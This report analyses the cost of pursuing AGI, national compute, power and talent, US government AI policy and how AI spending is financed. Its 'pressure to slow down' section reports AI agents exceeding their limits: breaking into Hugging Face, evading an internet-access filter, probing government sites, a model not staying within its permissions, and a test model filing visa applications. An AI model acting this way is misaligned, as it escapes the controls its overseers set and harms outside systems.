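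The estimate could also be too low for a newcomer. A country starting from nothing would have to pay for the years of experience, cleaned data and working software that a leader already has. Chips are also scarce. Rental prices per chip-hour rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1 and part of its successor, possibly at a large premium.

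The entry price needs a date more than any other number here. If it grows as fast as the leaders' spending, threefold to fourfold a year, it will be $36 billion to $48 billion by late 2027. Epoch AI doubts that such growth can last long. OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their compute faster than the world's total has grown, and they will eventually run out of spare chips to take over. After that, fourfold growth would require the world to more than double its yearly spending on AI chips and data centres, from perhaps $1 trillion.

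### Which money figures to trust

A company's net loss can be a misleading measure of what it spends on AI. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but its operating loss was $693 million. Of the net loss, $72.4 billion came from a change in the value of convertible notes (loans that investors can swap for shares) and similar instruments. When Anthropic's valuation rises, the notes are worth more to their holders, and accounting rules require the company to record the increase as a loss.

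Orders are weaker evidence than payments. By Tom's Hardware's count, Anthropic has signed up for roughly $800 billion of future computing capacity, many times what it has spent so far. An announcement may not even include a definite sum. When OpenAI and its partners announced the Stargate data centre project in January 2025, they gave a range of $100 billion to $500 billion by 2029.

The most quoted national figures come from Stanford HAI's AI Index. These are its totals for private investment in AI:

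| Country | 2025 ($bn) | 2013–2025 ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 285.9 | 757.3 |
| China | 12.4 | 131.8 |
| United Kingdom | 5.9 | 34.1 |
| France | 4.4 | 15.6 |
| Canada | 4.3 | 19.6 |
| India | 4.1 | 15.4 |
| Germany | 3.9 | 17.2 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2.0 | outside the top 15 |
| South Korea | 1.8 | 10.8 |
| Japan | 1.1 | 7.0 |
| United Arab Emirates | outside the top 15 | 4.2 |

Stanford HAI counts private financing, such as venture capital, for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. It reports mergers, minority stakes and public share offerings separately. More importantly for judging countries, the figure leaves out what companies spend from their own earnings, so the American total doesn't include a data centre that Google funds itself.

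The money investors put into a company isn't money it has spent. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. Adding private investment to capital expenditure also counts some dollars twice. For example, Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, Anthropic pays them for computing, and they spend money on data centres to provide it.

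China's total also leaves out the state's guidance funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, a fifth of their investment in all industries. That averages less than $8 billion a year. Adding this to the private total would still leave China far behind the United States, though the funds probably invested much more than the average in recent years.

The AI Index also tracks public spending, but its comparison between countries is less reliable. It reports $20.4 billion of US federal spending on AI from 2013 to 2024 and $3.7 billion in Europe. The US figure consists of $15.9 billion in grants, $3.9 billion in contracts and about $0.7 billion in "other transaction agreements", which are flexible contracts that agencies use outside the normal purchasing rules. The European figure covers only contracts, because Stanford HAI couldn't get consistent data on grants.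 The US and Europe spent almost the same amount on contracts.

Even that comparison is shaky. Many European contracts record the most an agency may spend, and Stanford HAI often can't tell how much it did spend. Europe here includes Britain, which has the largest total at $1.6 billion, followed by Germany at $505 million and France at $320 million. The figures for both Europe and the United States leave out tax breaks, state loans and shares that governments buy in companies. Little of the American money has much to do with AGI. In 2024, the health department and the National Science Foundation gave out nearly 80% of the AI-related grants, mostly for medical and university research.

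### The affordability test

To judge whether a country can pay, compare the entry price with three sources of money.

**The cash flow of its largest technology companies.** Operating cash flow is the cash a business brings in after paying its running costs. It is a better measure than revenue, most of which a company has already committed to wages and suppliers. If the entry price is less than about a fifth of the combined operating cash flow of the companies that might try, they can probably pay for years without outside help. The one-fifth threshold is a judgement, since those companies have other uses for their cash. Even very rich companies can spend more than their operating cash flow. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected the capital expenditure of the five big American hyperscalers to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

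Whether a country can afford an attempt depends partly on how much capital it can borrow or raise. Anthropic's $131 billion would cover almost 11 years at today's entry price of $12 billion a year, but less than three if the price tripled every year. In Britain, France, Canada and Germany, all AI companies together raised less than half the entry price in 2025. A government can also borrow. For a country with a $3 trillion economy, $12 billion is 0.4% of a year's output, which its government can afford if it wants to enough.

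American public spending on AI was about $5.9 billion in 2024, including grants, contracts and other agreements. Even the United States would have to double that and give all of it to one project to reach the entry price with public money. Most countries would have to take the money from other sciences or find new funds.

Suppose a country's technology companies generate $20 billion a year in cash, its AI start-ups raise $4 billion and its government spends $10 billion on all research. The entry price of $12 billion is 60% of the cash flow, three times the start-up capital and more than the research budget. A determined government could still pay for one year by combining these sources or borrowing. If the price tripled, the second year would cost $36 billion, more than all three sources combined.

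The test applies to the country whose companies or government would pay, not to one that only hosts a foreign company's data centre.

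## How to count a country's chips, electricity and researchers

A country that can afford the entry price still has to turn the money into chips, electricity and staff. A count of these can cover what is located in the country or what its companies hold, and the two can differ widely. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 positions. Swiss companies hold nine of them, but activity in Switzerland accounts for only one. Vietnamese companies hold one, while activity in Vietnam accounts for four. In either case, the government doesn't necessarily control the work.

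### Where the chips stand

One way to count compute is to list the data centres in each country and add up their chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* did this for March 2025 and found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power and China 15%. The totals were 850,000 H100-equivalents for the United States, 110,000 for China and 50,000 for the European Union.

The list is based mainly on public announcements, and its compilers estimate that it covers 10–20% of the world's AI computing power, including about half of Meta's and none of Apple's. Adding one large site could noticeably change a country's share. China had about 40% of the listed computing power at the start of 2022, and the compilers don't know whether that was its real share or the result of gaps in their data.

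The size of the American lead over China also depends on the unit. The United States has five times as much compute as China going by the percentages, but nearly eight times as much in H100-equivalents. The percentages compare how fast the chips work with 16-bit numbers, while H100-equivalents use the shortest numbers each chip can handle, often 8-bit. American machines gain more speed from the shorter numbers.

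Customs records give a fuller picture. Epoch AI used them to calculate shares of computing power since 2022, which were 72% for the United States and about 10% for China. *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter from Banyan Hill, gives the American share by year: 60% to 63% from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. A newsletter isn't the best source for the yearly figures, but its totals match Epoch AI's. It also reports that China received 18% of the chips by number, nearly double its share by computing power.

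### Who owns them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts AI chips by owner. It starts from the number of chips each designer has sold and divides them among the buyers, using company accounts, capital spending and analysts' estimates. The five big American hyperscalers' share of the world's total rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million.

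Chinese companies owned just over 5%. That is about half of China's share in the customs count, probably in part because Epoch AI left smuggled chips out of the ownership figures.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, gives China 11.5% of the world's compute. It counts the same chips as Epoch AI's ownership data but measures them in gigawatts, and Chinese hardware uses more power for the same work. If China has 11.5% of the power and 5% of the computing, a gigawatt of Chinese-owned chips does only about 40% as much computing as a gigawatt elsewhere.

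| What it counts | Date | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known clusters, by location | March 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Chips supplied, by destination | 2022 to mid-2026 | 72% | about 10% | 18% |
| Chips owned, in H100-equivalents | End of 2025 | 71% (five hyperscalers only) | just over 5% | up to 24%, including smaller American owners |
| Chips owned, in gigawatts | About the start of 2026 | no figure | 11.5% | no figure |

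Europe 2031 assumes that Europe has about 5% of the world's AI compute, down from 6–7% in early 2025. The 5% figure may be too high. The European sites the paper lists add up to about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. The world had about 30 gigawatts at the start of that year, and Europe 2031 estimates that this total grows about 2.2-fold annually. At that rate, the listed sites would make up only about 3% of the total by the end of the year, though the list leaves out ordinary cloud data centres that may contain some AI chips.

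Counting chips by location or owner doesn't show who uses them. OpenAI could use about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, but it rents nearly all of its compute. Chinese companies also rent, and ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026 was in foreign data centres, many of them in the Malaysian state of Johor. The chips in Johor would be counted as Malaysia's by location, or as belonging to whoever built the site by ownership. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* included both rented and smuggled chips and estimated China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in the spring of 2026, at most a seventh of the world's total.

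Ownership and rental contracts are better evidence than location of who is pursuing AGI, but location matters when a government wants to tax a data centre, cut off its power or forbid it to serve certain customers.

### How the Emirates came second in a ranking

TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* put the United States first with 39.7 million H100-equivalents and the United Arab Emirates second with 23.1 million. Saudi Arabia came third with 7.2 million, ahead of South Korea, France and India. China came seventh with 400,000.

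These numbers can't be counts of chips that existed in 2025. The ten countries in the ranking add up to about 79 million H100-equivalents, while Stanford HAI put the whole world's capacity at 17.1 million at the end of that year. The Stanford total is probably a little low, because it grew by only 0.5 million in the last quarter after growing by 3.9 million in the quarter before. But even 20 million would be only about a quarter of the ranking's total.

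TRG Datacenters' own figures for the Emirates are also inconsistent. Its ranking gives the country 188,000 chips, so each chip would have to do the work of about 123 H100s, while the best chips on sale in 2025 did the work of two or three. The ranking also gives the Emirates 6.4 gigawatts of power capacity. At $30 billion per gigawatt, the lower of the two prices in the previous section, those sites would have cost about $190 billion. That is almost as much as the $200 billion TRG Datacenters gives for the whole world's investment in AI infrastructure.

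TRG Datacenters almost certainly counted planned sites. It took 746 clusters from Epoch AI's database, which also lists clusters that companies have only announced. Federal Reserve staff (2026) charted the same data but showed planned expansion separately, with dates running to 2030. The sizes of announced projects also roughly match TRG Datacenters' figures. Europe 2031 lists a 5-gigawatt project in the Emirates and a 3-gigawatt one in South Korea, and TRG Datacenters gives South Korea exactly 3 gigawatts.

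Counting planned sites also explains why China ranked so low. Federal Reserve staff left China out of their chart of planned clusters because they had too little information about Chinese projects, and they treated even the figures for running systems as lower bounds. TRG Datacenters therefore compared other countries' plans with a partial list of what China already had.

A fairer estimate for the United States starts from the 850,000 H100-equivalents listed as running in March 2025. The list's compilers thought each country's true capacity was five to ten times higher, which would put the US total at 4 to 9 million.

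Some counts, such as Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), separate the Nvidia chips each owner has deployed from those being installed and those only announced. A quick check on any other ranking is to add up all the countries and compare the sum with the world total for the same date. The date matters because the total is growing fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, computing capacity grew about 2.6-fold in a year, and at that rate the 20 million H100-equivalents of late 2025 would be about 50 million by the end of 2026. Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

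### Why money alone doesn't buy chips

Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and chips designed by Google and Amazon provide much of the rest. All three companies outsource their chip manufacturing, nearly all of it to TSMC in Taiwan.

TSMC prints the circuits onto discs of silicon, called wafers, with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML can build. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle. The leading makers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a single package, a process it calls CoWoS. Epoch AI tracks the supply of wafers, memory and packaging separately because a shortage of any one delays the finished chip.

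A new factory or packaging line takes years to build, so a sudden rise in demand mostly raises prices. Europe 2031 argues that suppliers are working close to full capacity. If so, more chips for one country means fewer for another. It forecasts that about 700 EUV machines will exist by 2031. If half of their output went to AI, they could make 390 to 430 gigawatts' worth of chips between 2026 and 2031, but shortages of memory or packaging could reduce that number.

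A government with $12 billion therefore has to compete with hyperscalers that order far more and have bought from the same suppliers for years. It may also need permission from the US government. ByteDance and Alibaba, two of China's richest technology companies, applied for 1.12 million Nvidia H200 chips for their data centres in Southeast Asia. The US Commerce Department returned the applications without acting on them, according to ChinaTalk.

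Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands can delay every other country's attempt at AGI, whether or not anyone there is trying to build it. The United States depends on them too, although TSMC began expanding its American production in 2025.

### Electricity

China has far more generating capacity than any other country and is adding to it much faster. By official figures, it had about 3,900 gigawatts at the end of 2025, over 500 more than a year earlier. The United States had roughly 1,300 and added about 53 that year. Most of China's new capacity is solar and wind, which produce their full output only part of the time. Even if the additions averaged only a fifth of their rated output, they would supply 100 gigawatts, more than three times the 29.6 gigawatts that Stanford HAI estimated as the capacity of all the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025.

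A useful way to compare countries is by the share of their yearly electricity generation that a one-gigawatt site would use. Running at full power all year, the site would use 8.76 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours).

| Country | Generation in 2024, rounded (terawatt-hours) | Share that a one-gigawatt site would use |
|---|---|---|
| China | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| United States | 4,400 | 0.2% |
| Canada | 620 | 1.4% |
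| France | 540 | 1.6% |
| Germany | 490 | 1.8% |
| United Kingdom | 280 | 3.1% |
| United Arab Emirates | 170 | 5.2% |

All of these countries generate enough electricity for a site of that size. Getting it to a particular place is harder, because the local lines and substations may not have enough spare capacity. A typical US power plant completed in 2023 began supplying electricity about five years after requesting a grid connection. In 2024 the main utility in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, warned that big new sites there could wait up to seven years to be connected. Around Dublin, the grid operator stopped approving new data centres for several years.

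A seven-year wait for a grid connection is longer than the five-year chip life assumed in the cost of a gigawatt, so sensible developers don't buy chips until the connection is certain. Some American developers install their own gas turbines instead of waiting. China's planners can choose data centre sites and power lines together, and since 2022 a national programme has steered data centres towards western provinces with spare power.

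China's advantage in electricity is worth less than these figures suggest because its chips need about two and a half times as much power for the same work. Still, China's AI data centres had only about 3.4 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, which was 11.5% of the world total and less than a thousandth of the country's generating capacity. China has too few good chips to use the power it has, while American companies can get the chips but have trouble finding sites with enough power to run them. ChinaTalk expects all American data centres to have a combined capacity of 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026, about 4% of the country's generating capacity.

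### Researchers

Zeki, a company that identifies AI researchers by their papers, data sets and models, produced the widest recent count, which Stanford HAI published. For 2025 it found 220,520 "top AI authors and inventors" working in the United States. India came next with 50,460, followed by Germany (48,520), the United Kingdom (34,370), Canada (31,450) and France (18,820). Relative to population, Switzerland and Singapore lead with about 110 per 100,000 people, compared with 76 in Canada, 65 in the United States and 27 in France.

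Zeki's count leaves out China, the country people most want to compare with others. China's published research suggests that it has many AI researchers. China produced 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, up from 33 in 2021.

The count is also broad: its "top" researchers include many who work on medical images or factory software. The estimate of the entry price assumed a thousand researchers and engineers, and even the United Arab Emirates has about 3,090 people on Zeki's list. Most countries lack people who have already trained a very large model and know how it goes wrong, and there is no public count of them. These people work mostly at a few companies that publish less than they used to.

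A narrower method is to count papers at NeurIPS, one of the field's main academic conferences. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) reproduces a count by *The Economist* that assigns each paper to the country where its first author works. The United States and China lead that count.

Many researchers work outside the country where they trained. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, by the think tank MacroPolo, traced the careers of roughly the top fifth of researchers at the 2022 conference. Of these, 47% had taken their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, but 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. These figures are four years old, but they show how much American laboratories have relied on people educated elsewhere, above all in China.

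Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. The net flow, arrivals minus departures, averaged 26.0 in 2025, down from a peak of 324.6 in 2022. If these are people per month, as the twelve-month averaging suggests, the United States gained about 310 people in the year, on top of the 220,520 already there.

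Nearly every other country's flow was smaller still. The United Kingdom gained 5.2, Saudi Arabia 3.1 and the United Arab Emirates 2.6. France neither gained nor lost, while Germany lost 2.4, Canada lost 7.1 and India lost 16.9. So the researchers who no longer move to the United States haven't gone to any one rival on the list, though a move to China would show up only as a departure.

American policy has probably made the fall worse. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications to bring in workers from abroad on H-1B visas, the usual route for skilled foreign workers. His administration also cancelled many research grants that year and proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half, though Congress refused most of the cut. New foreign enrolment at American universities fell by 17% that autumn, according to the Institute of International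 Education.

These measures can't account for the whole decline, since the flow peaked in 2022. The latest fall may also look steeper than it was, because Zeki finds people through their published work, and someone who moved in 2025 may not have published from their new address yet. Fewer foreign students now would mean fewer experienced researchers around 2030, but wouldn't reduce the laboratories' current staff.

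## United States: who is aiming at AGI and what the government does

American companies own most of the world's AI chips, and several of them openly aim at AGI. The federal government wants the country to lead in AI and helps the companies in many ways. Whether that counts as a national AGI programme depends on who sets the goal, who pays for the work and who can stop it.

### What the companies say they are building

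The best evidence of the companies' aims comes from people who control staff and budgets:

- OpenAI's Charter commits the company to "attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI".
- Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, told the staff working on its Gemini models in February 2025 that "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot", in a memo that the New York Times reported. Google DeepMind called its account of its safety work that April *Taking a responsible path to AGI*.
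- Mark Zuckerberg promised in July 2025 that Meta would bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone.
- Elon Musk launched xAI in July 2023 with the aim of building "a good AGI" that would try to understand the universe. His rocket company, SpaceX, now owns xAI.
- Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* he wrote about "powerful AI" instead and compared it to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

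What Amodei calls "powerful AI" goes beyond most definitions of AGI, because it would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and could work alone for days or weeks. Zuckerberg's aim is vaguer. He contrasts his personal assistants with rivals' plans to automate all valuable work, but in January 2024 he had described building general intelligence as Meta's long-term vision.

OpenAI also aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a target it repeated in *Research acceleration* in September 2026. At the same time, it announced that it had reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human help, according to Help Net Security. An automated AI researcher wouldn't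 necessarily be AGI, but OpenAI could use it to speed up the rest of its work.

### What Washington means by "super intelligence"

President Trump, who habitually calls AI "super intelligence", signed Executive Order 14434 on 29 September 2026. It tells federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in most of their documents. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the two terms mean the same thing in law for now. A promise of American leadership in super intelligence therefore covers all kinds of AI, including software that reads X-rays.

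The order also gave the president's science adviser until late November to propose a legal definition of the new term. The proposal need not be public, and only Congress can change the definition in the statutes. Trump has gone well beyond the order. In October he called anyone who still uses the old term "THE ENEMY", and on 28 November he wrote that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, would soon make the new term mandatory, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*.

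### Plans, science projects and a voluntary accord

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, with more than 90 proposed federal actions. Its aims include faster private innovation and more infrastructure, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. In the introduction, which Chiang reproduces on a personal website, three officials describe the plan as policy recommendations for achieving "global AI dominance". The recommendations carry no money or legal force, but Trump signed three executive orders the same day that bind federal agencies. The orders speed up permits for large data centres, promote exports of American AI, and stop agencies from buying models that the administration considers ideologically biased.

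The Genesis Mission is closer to a government AI project. Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025 and compared its urgency and ambition with those of the Manhattan Project. The order puts the Department of Energy in charge of connecting its national laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data, training models on that data, and using them to speed up research in fields such as fusion and biotechnology. Physicists at Princeton, for instance, are building a digital copy of their main fusion experiment.

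An executive order can't appropriate money, so Genesis depends on what Congress gives the department. In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million for the mission, less than 3% of the entry price of $12 billion a year. Critics object that some of the funding isn't new, because the administration cut other research and moved money to Genesis.

Genesis relies on companies for much of its technology. Nvidia, Google and OpenAI were among 24 technology companies that met officials in December 2025 to coordinate on the mission, according to Long (2025), in *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives*. Argonne National Laboratory is working with Nvidia and Oracle on two AI supercomputers. The larger one, Solstice, is planned to have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If each chip is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, Solstice will have the computing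 power of 250,000 H100s, about a twentieth of what Google owned at the end of 2025. That is enough to train a large model, but the mission's purpose is scientific discovery, and the order doesn't direct the department to build AGI.

The armed forces are mainly customers of AI companies. In May 2026 the Pentagon reached agreements with eight of them to use their systems on its classified networks, according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The next month Trump signed an order encouraging developers to give the government access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

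Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The single page commits each company to four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, including for attempts to break into other computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator checks it again.
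4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole arrangement.

The accord isn't a law. The government doesn't appoint the auditors or prescribe a way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could both comply with very different checks. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees it as a move away from the pre-release scrutiny that Trump ordered in June. On 3 December the White House added dates. The companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and their board committees aim to meet by that later date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

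### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to coordinate federal work on AI and, in his words, "to ensure that America continues to lead". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. His three vice-chairs come from the Pentagon, the federal personnel office and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff.

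The Super Intelligence Force is much less powerful than its name suggests. It isn't a research laboratory, and its charter has it work under the government's existing powers. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government should do about them. The period began when it adopted its charter on 15 October (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), so the report is due around 12 February 2027. Officials expect industry to keep the main role in managing AI's risks, according to the Wall Street Journal's account in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*.

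The Force's leaders have nonetheless warned companies that they won't tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Members discussed no new rules at the first meeting, but the charter reportedly includes the question of whether the law should require laboratories to report security breaches (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Until Congress passes such a law, enforcing the warning depends on agencies whose heads sit on the Force, such as the FTC, and on the Justice Department. The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November, partly to stop foreign states from misusing American AI (Bracewell, *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026).

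Trump has also ruled out international limits. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to News' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He also called the technology "almost completely good" and said that its bad elements needed careful management. The administration will still cooperate with allies to protect the American lead. Four days before his remarks, the United States and nine partners, including Japan, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*.

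### Is there an American Manhattan Project for AGI?

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created to advise it on China, urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the commission's leading recommendation. It also wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon to give the industry a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill rated orders before any others.

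| | USCC proposal, November 2024 | What exists in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Acquire AGI ahead of rivals | Lead the world in AI generally |
| Money | Congress pays for a dedicated programme | Companies and their investors pay for frontier models |
| Contracts | Pay companies to reach AGI faster | Buy AI services and fund scientific research |
| Supplies | Top defence priority for what developers need | Faster permits for data centres |
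| Authority | Government sets the goal | Companies choose what to train and when to release it |

One argument for calling the present arrangement a state pursuit is that officials want the country to be first. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" and argued that being first would put the country in a better position to deal with the dangers, particularly those from adversaries. The commission's reasoning was similar. Another argument is that the government supports the companies with military contracts, data centre permits and export controls.

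The companies' role doesn't settle the question either, because a state can pursue a goal through contractors. The original Manhattan Project depended on private firms, including DuPont, which built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford.

DuPont, however, built what the Army ordered, with the Army's money, on government land. No federal agency has ordered an AGI from OpenAI or Google. The companies set that goal themselves, years before the Action Plan, and would probably keep it if every programme described above ended. If the companies stopped, the government would still have its scientific supercomputers, but no frontier model and no organisation that knows how to train one.

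Congress has come closest to adopting AGI as a government concern in the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* requires the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials on advanced AI by 1 April 2026. The committee's tasks include forecasting which technologies could lead to AGI. Its purpose is to prepare for AGI, whoever builds it, and not to run a programme to build it.

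The US government backs private companies pursuing AGI, so "national AGI programme" is the wrong name for the effort. The name would fit if Congress funded training runs whose stated purpose was AGI, or if officials began to decide what the companies train.

### The pressure to slow down

The question of who makes those decisions came up in the summer and autumn of 2026. In July, during a cybersecurity test, a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In response, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. Axios reported on 18 August that this pause would last two weeks. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. That pause is over, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

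A broader pause followed within weeks. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around the filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and announced that it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press linked the decision to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI promised to resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. It has probably resumed at least part of the work, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and would have had to test the model with tools first, but the release doesn't show whether every paused run has restarted.

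OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within its permissions, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters carried on 28 September. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out between two and seven weeks after the shelved model was due.

Anthropic asked for more lasting measures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators whatever its rivals did, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI.

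The proposal for evaluators has advanced furthest, because the accord's signatories now have a deadline for hiring auditors. An auditor visiting to check a company's controls may still see much less than an evaluator who works there every day. Little has changed on the pace of development. The signatories plan to meet regularly about safety standards, but that doesn't commit them to building more slowly, and Anthropic itself released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay. Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. The United States and China agreed in September to hold talks on AI, but Trump's speech in Shenzhen makes it unlikely that those talks will produce a binding limit.

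Trump also said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", just after pauses by OpenAI, one of the country's leading developers. OpenAI presented the pauses as its own decisions and chose when to release its next model, whereas officials would have made those choices in a government programme.

### The verdict

1. Does anyone there aim at AGI? Yes. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI use the term, while Anthropic and Meta describe the same sort of system or a stronger one. The government's stated aim is to lead in AI, which doesn't commit it to AGI.
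2. Does anyone there train models near the frontier? Yes. American developers set the frontier against which everyone else's lag is measured, and the strongest models come from at least three separate companies. If one of them stopped, as OpenAI partly did in September, the country would remain at the frontier.
3. Is anyone spending money on it, or only announcing money? Companies are spending it. OpenAI's $16 billion on compute in 2025 was more than the entry price for late 2026, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in a single quarter of 2026. Both totals include the cost of serving customers.
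4. Who controls the work? Domestic companies do. Musk controls SpaceX, and Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's votes. Brin and his fellow founder Larry Page together hold about half of the votes in Google's parent company. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and a trust has the right to choose most of Anthropic's. None of these arrangements gives the government a vote, though it can put pressure on the companies through contracts, investigations and export rules.

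| Country | Who aims at AGI | Lag of best home-trained model | Money spent | Who controls the work | Verdict and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta | 0 months | OpenAI alone: about $16 billion on compute in 2025 | Domestic companies | Pursuing AGI in the full sense, through private companies with government support (December 2026) |

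## United States: how the spending is paid for and whether it can last

OpenAI and Anthropic get money from investors and customers, then pay much of it to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other cloud companies for computing. The cloud companies build the data centres with their own profits and, increasingly, borrowed money.

| Source of money | Latest 2026 figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Profits | $182 billion in the third quarter | Operating profit of Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX |
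| Borrowing | $680 billion by October | New debt for data centres and other advanced computing |
| Private investors | $122 billion | OpenAI's funding round early in the year |
| Stock market | $81.3 billion | Anthropic's first public share sale, in November |
| Suppliers | $26 billion | Anthropic shares that chipmakers and cloud companies bought alongside that sale |

These amounts overlap, so they can't be added up.

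### Profits and debt

Profits have covered most of the spending so far, but the margin is disappearing. The profit figure in the table comes from LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). In the same quarter, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone had capital expenditure of more than $210 billion. Profit understates the cash available for this spending, because accountants subtract the wear on old equipment from it although no cash leaves the company. But Amazon's capital expenditure also exceeded its operating cash flow, by $42.4 billion over twelve months, according to AktienCheck's *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026).

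Companies borrow the difference. The Federal Reserve first examined this debt closely in November. According to Schroeder (2026), in *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*, the debt makes up nearly a third of all new investment-grade borrowing by non-financial companies, up from less than 6% three years ago. Investment-grade borrowers are those that lenders consider unlikely to default. Public debt outstanding for advanced computing exceeds $1.1 trillion, not counting loans from private funds, according to 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*. Reuters counts just over $500 billion of AI-related debt issued in 2026, less than the Fed's $680 billion. The hyperscalers account for $279 billion of the Reuters total, more than two and a half times what they issued in all of 2025.

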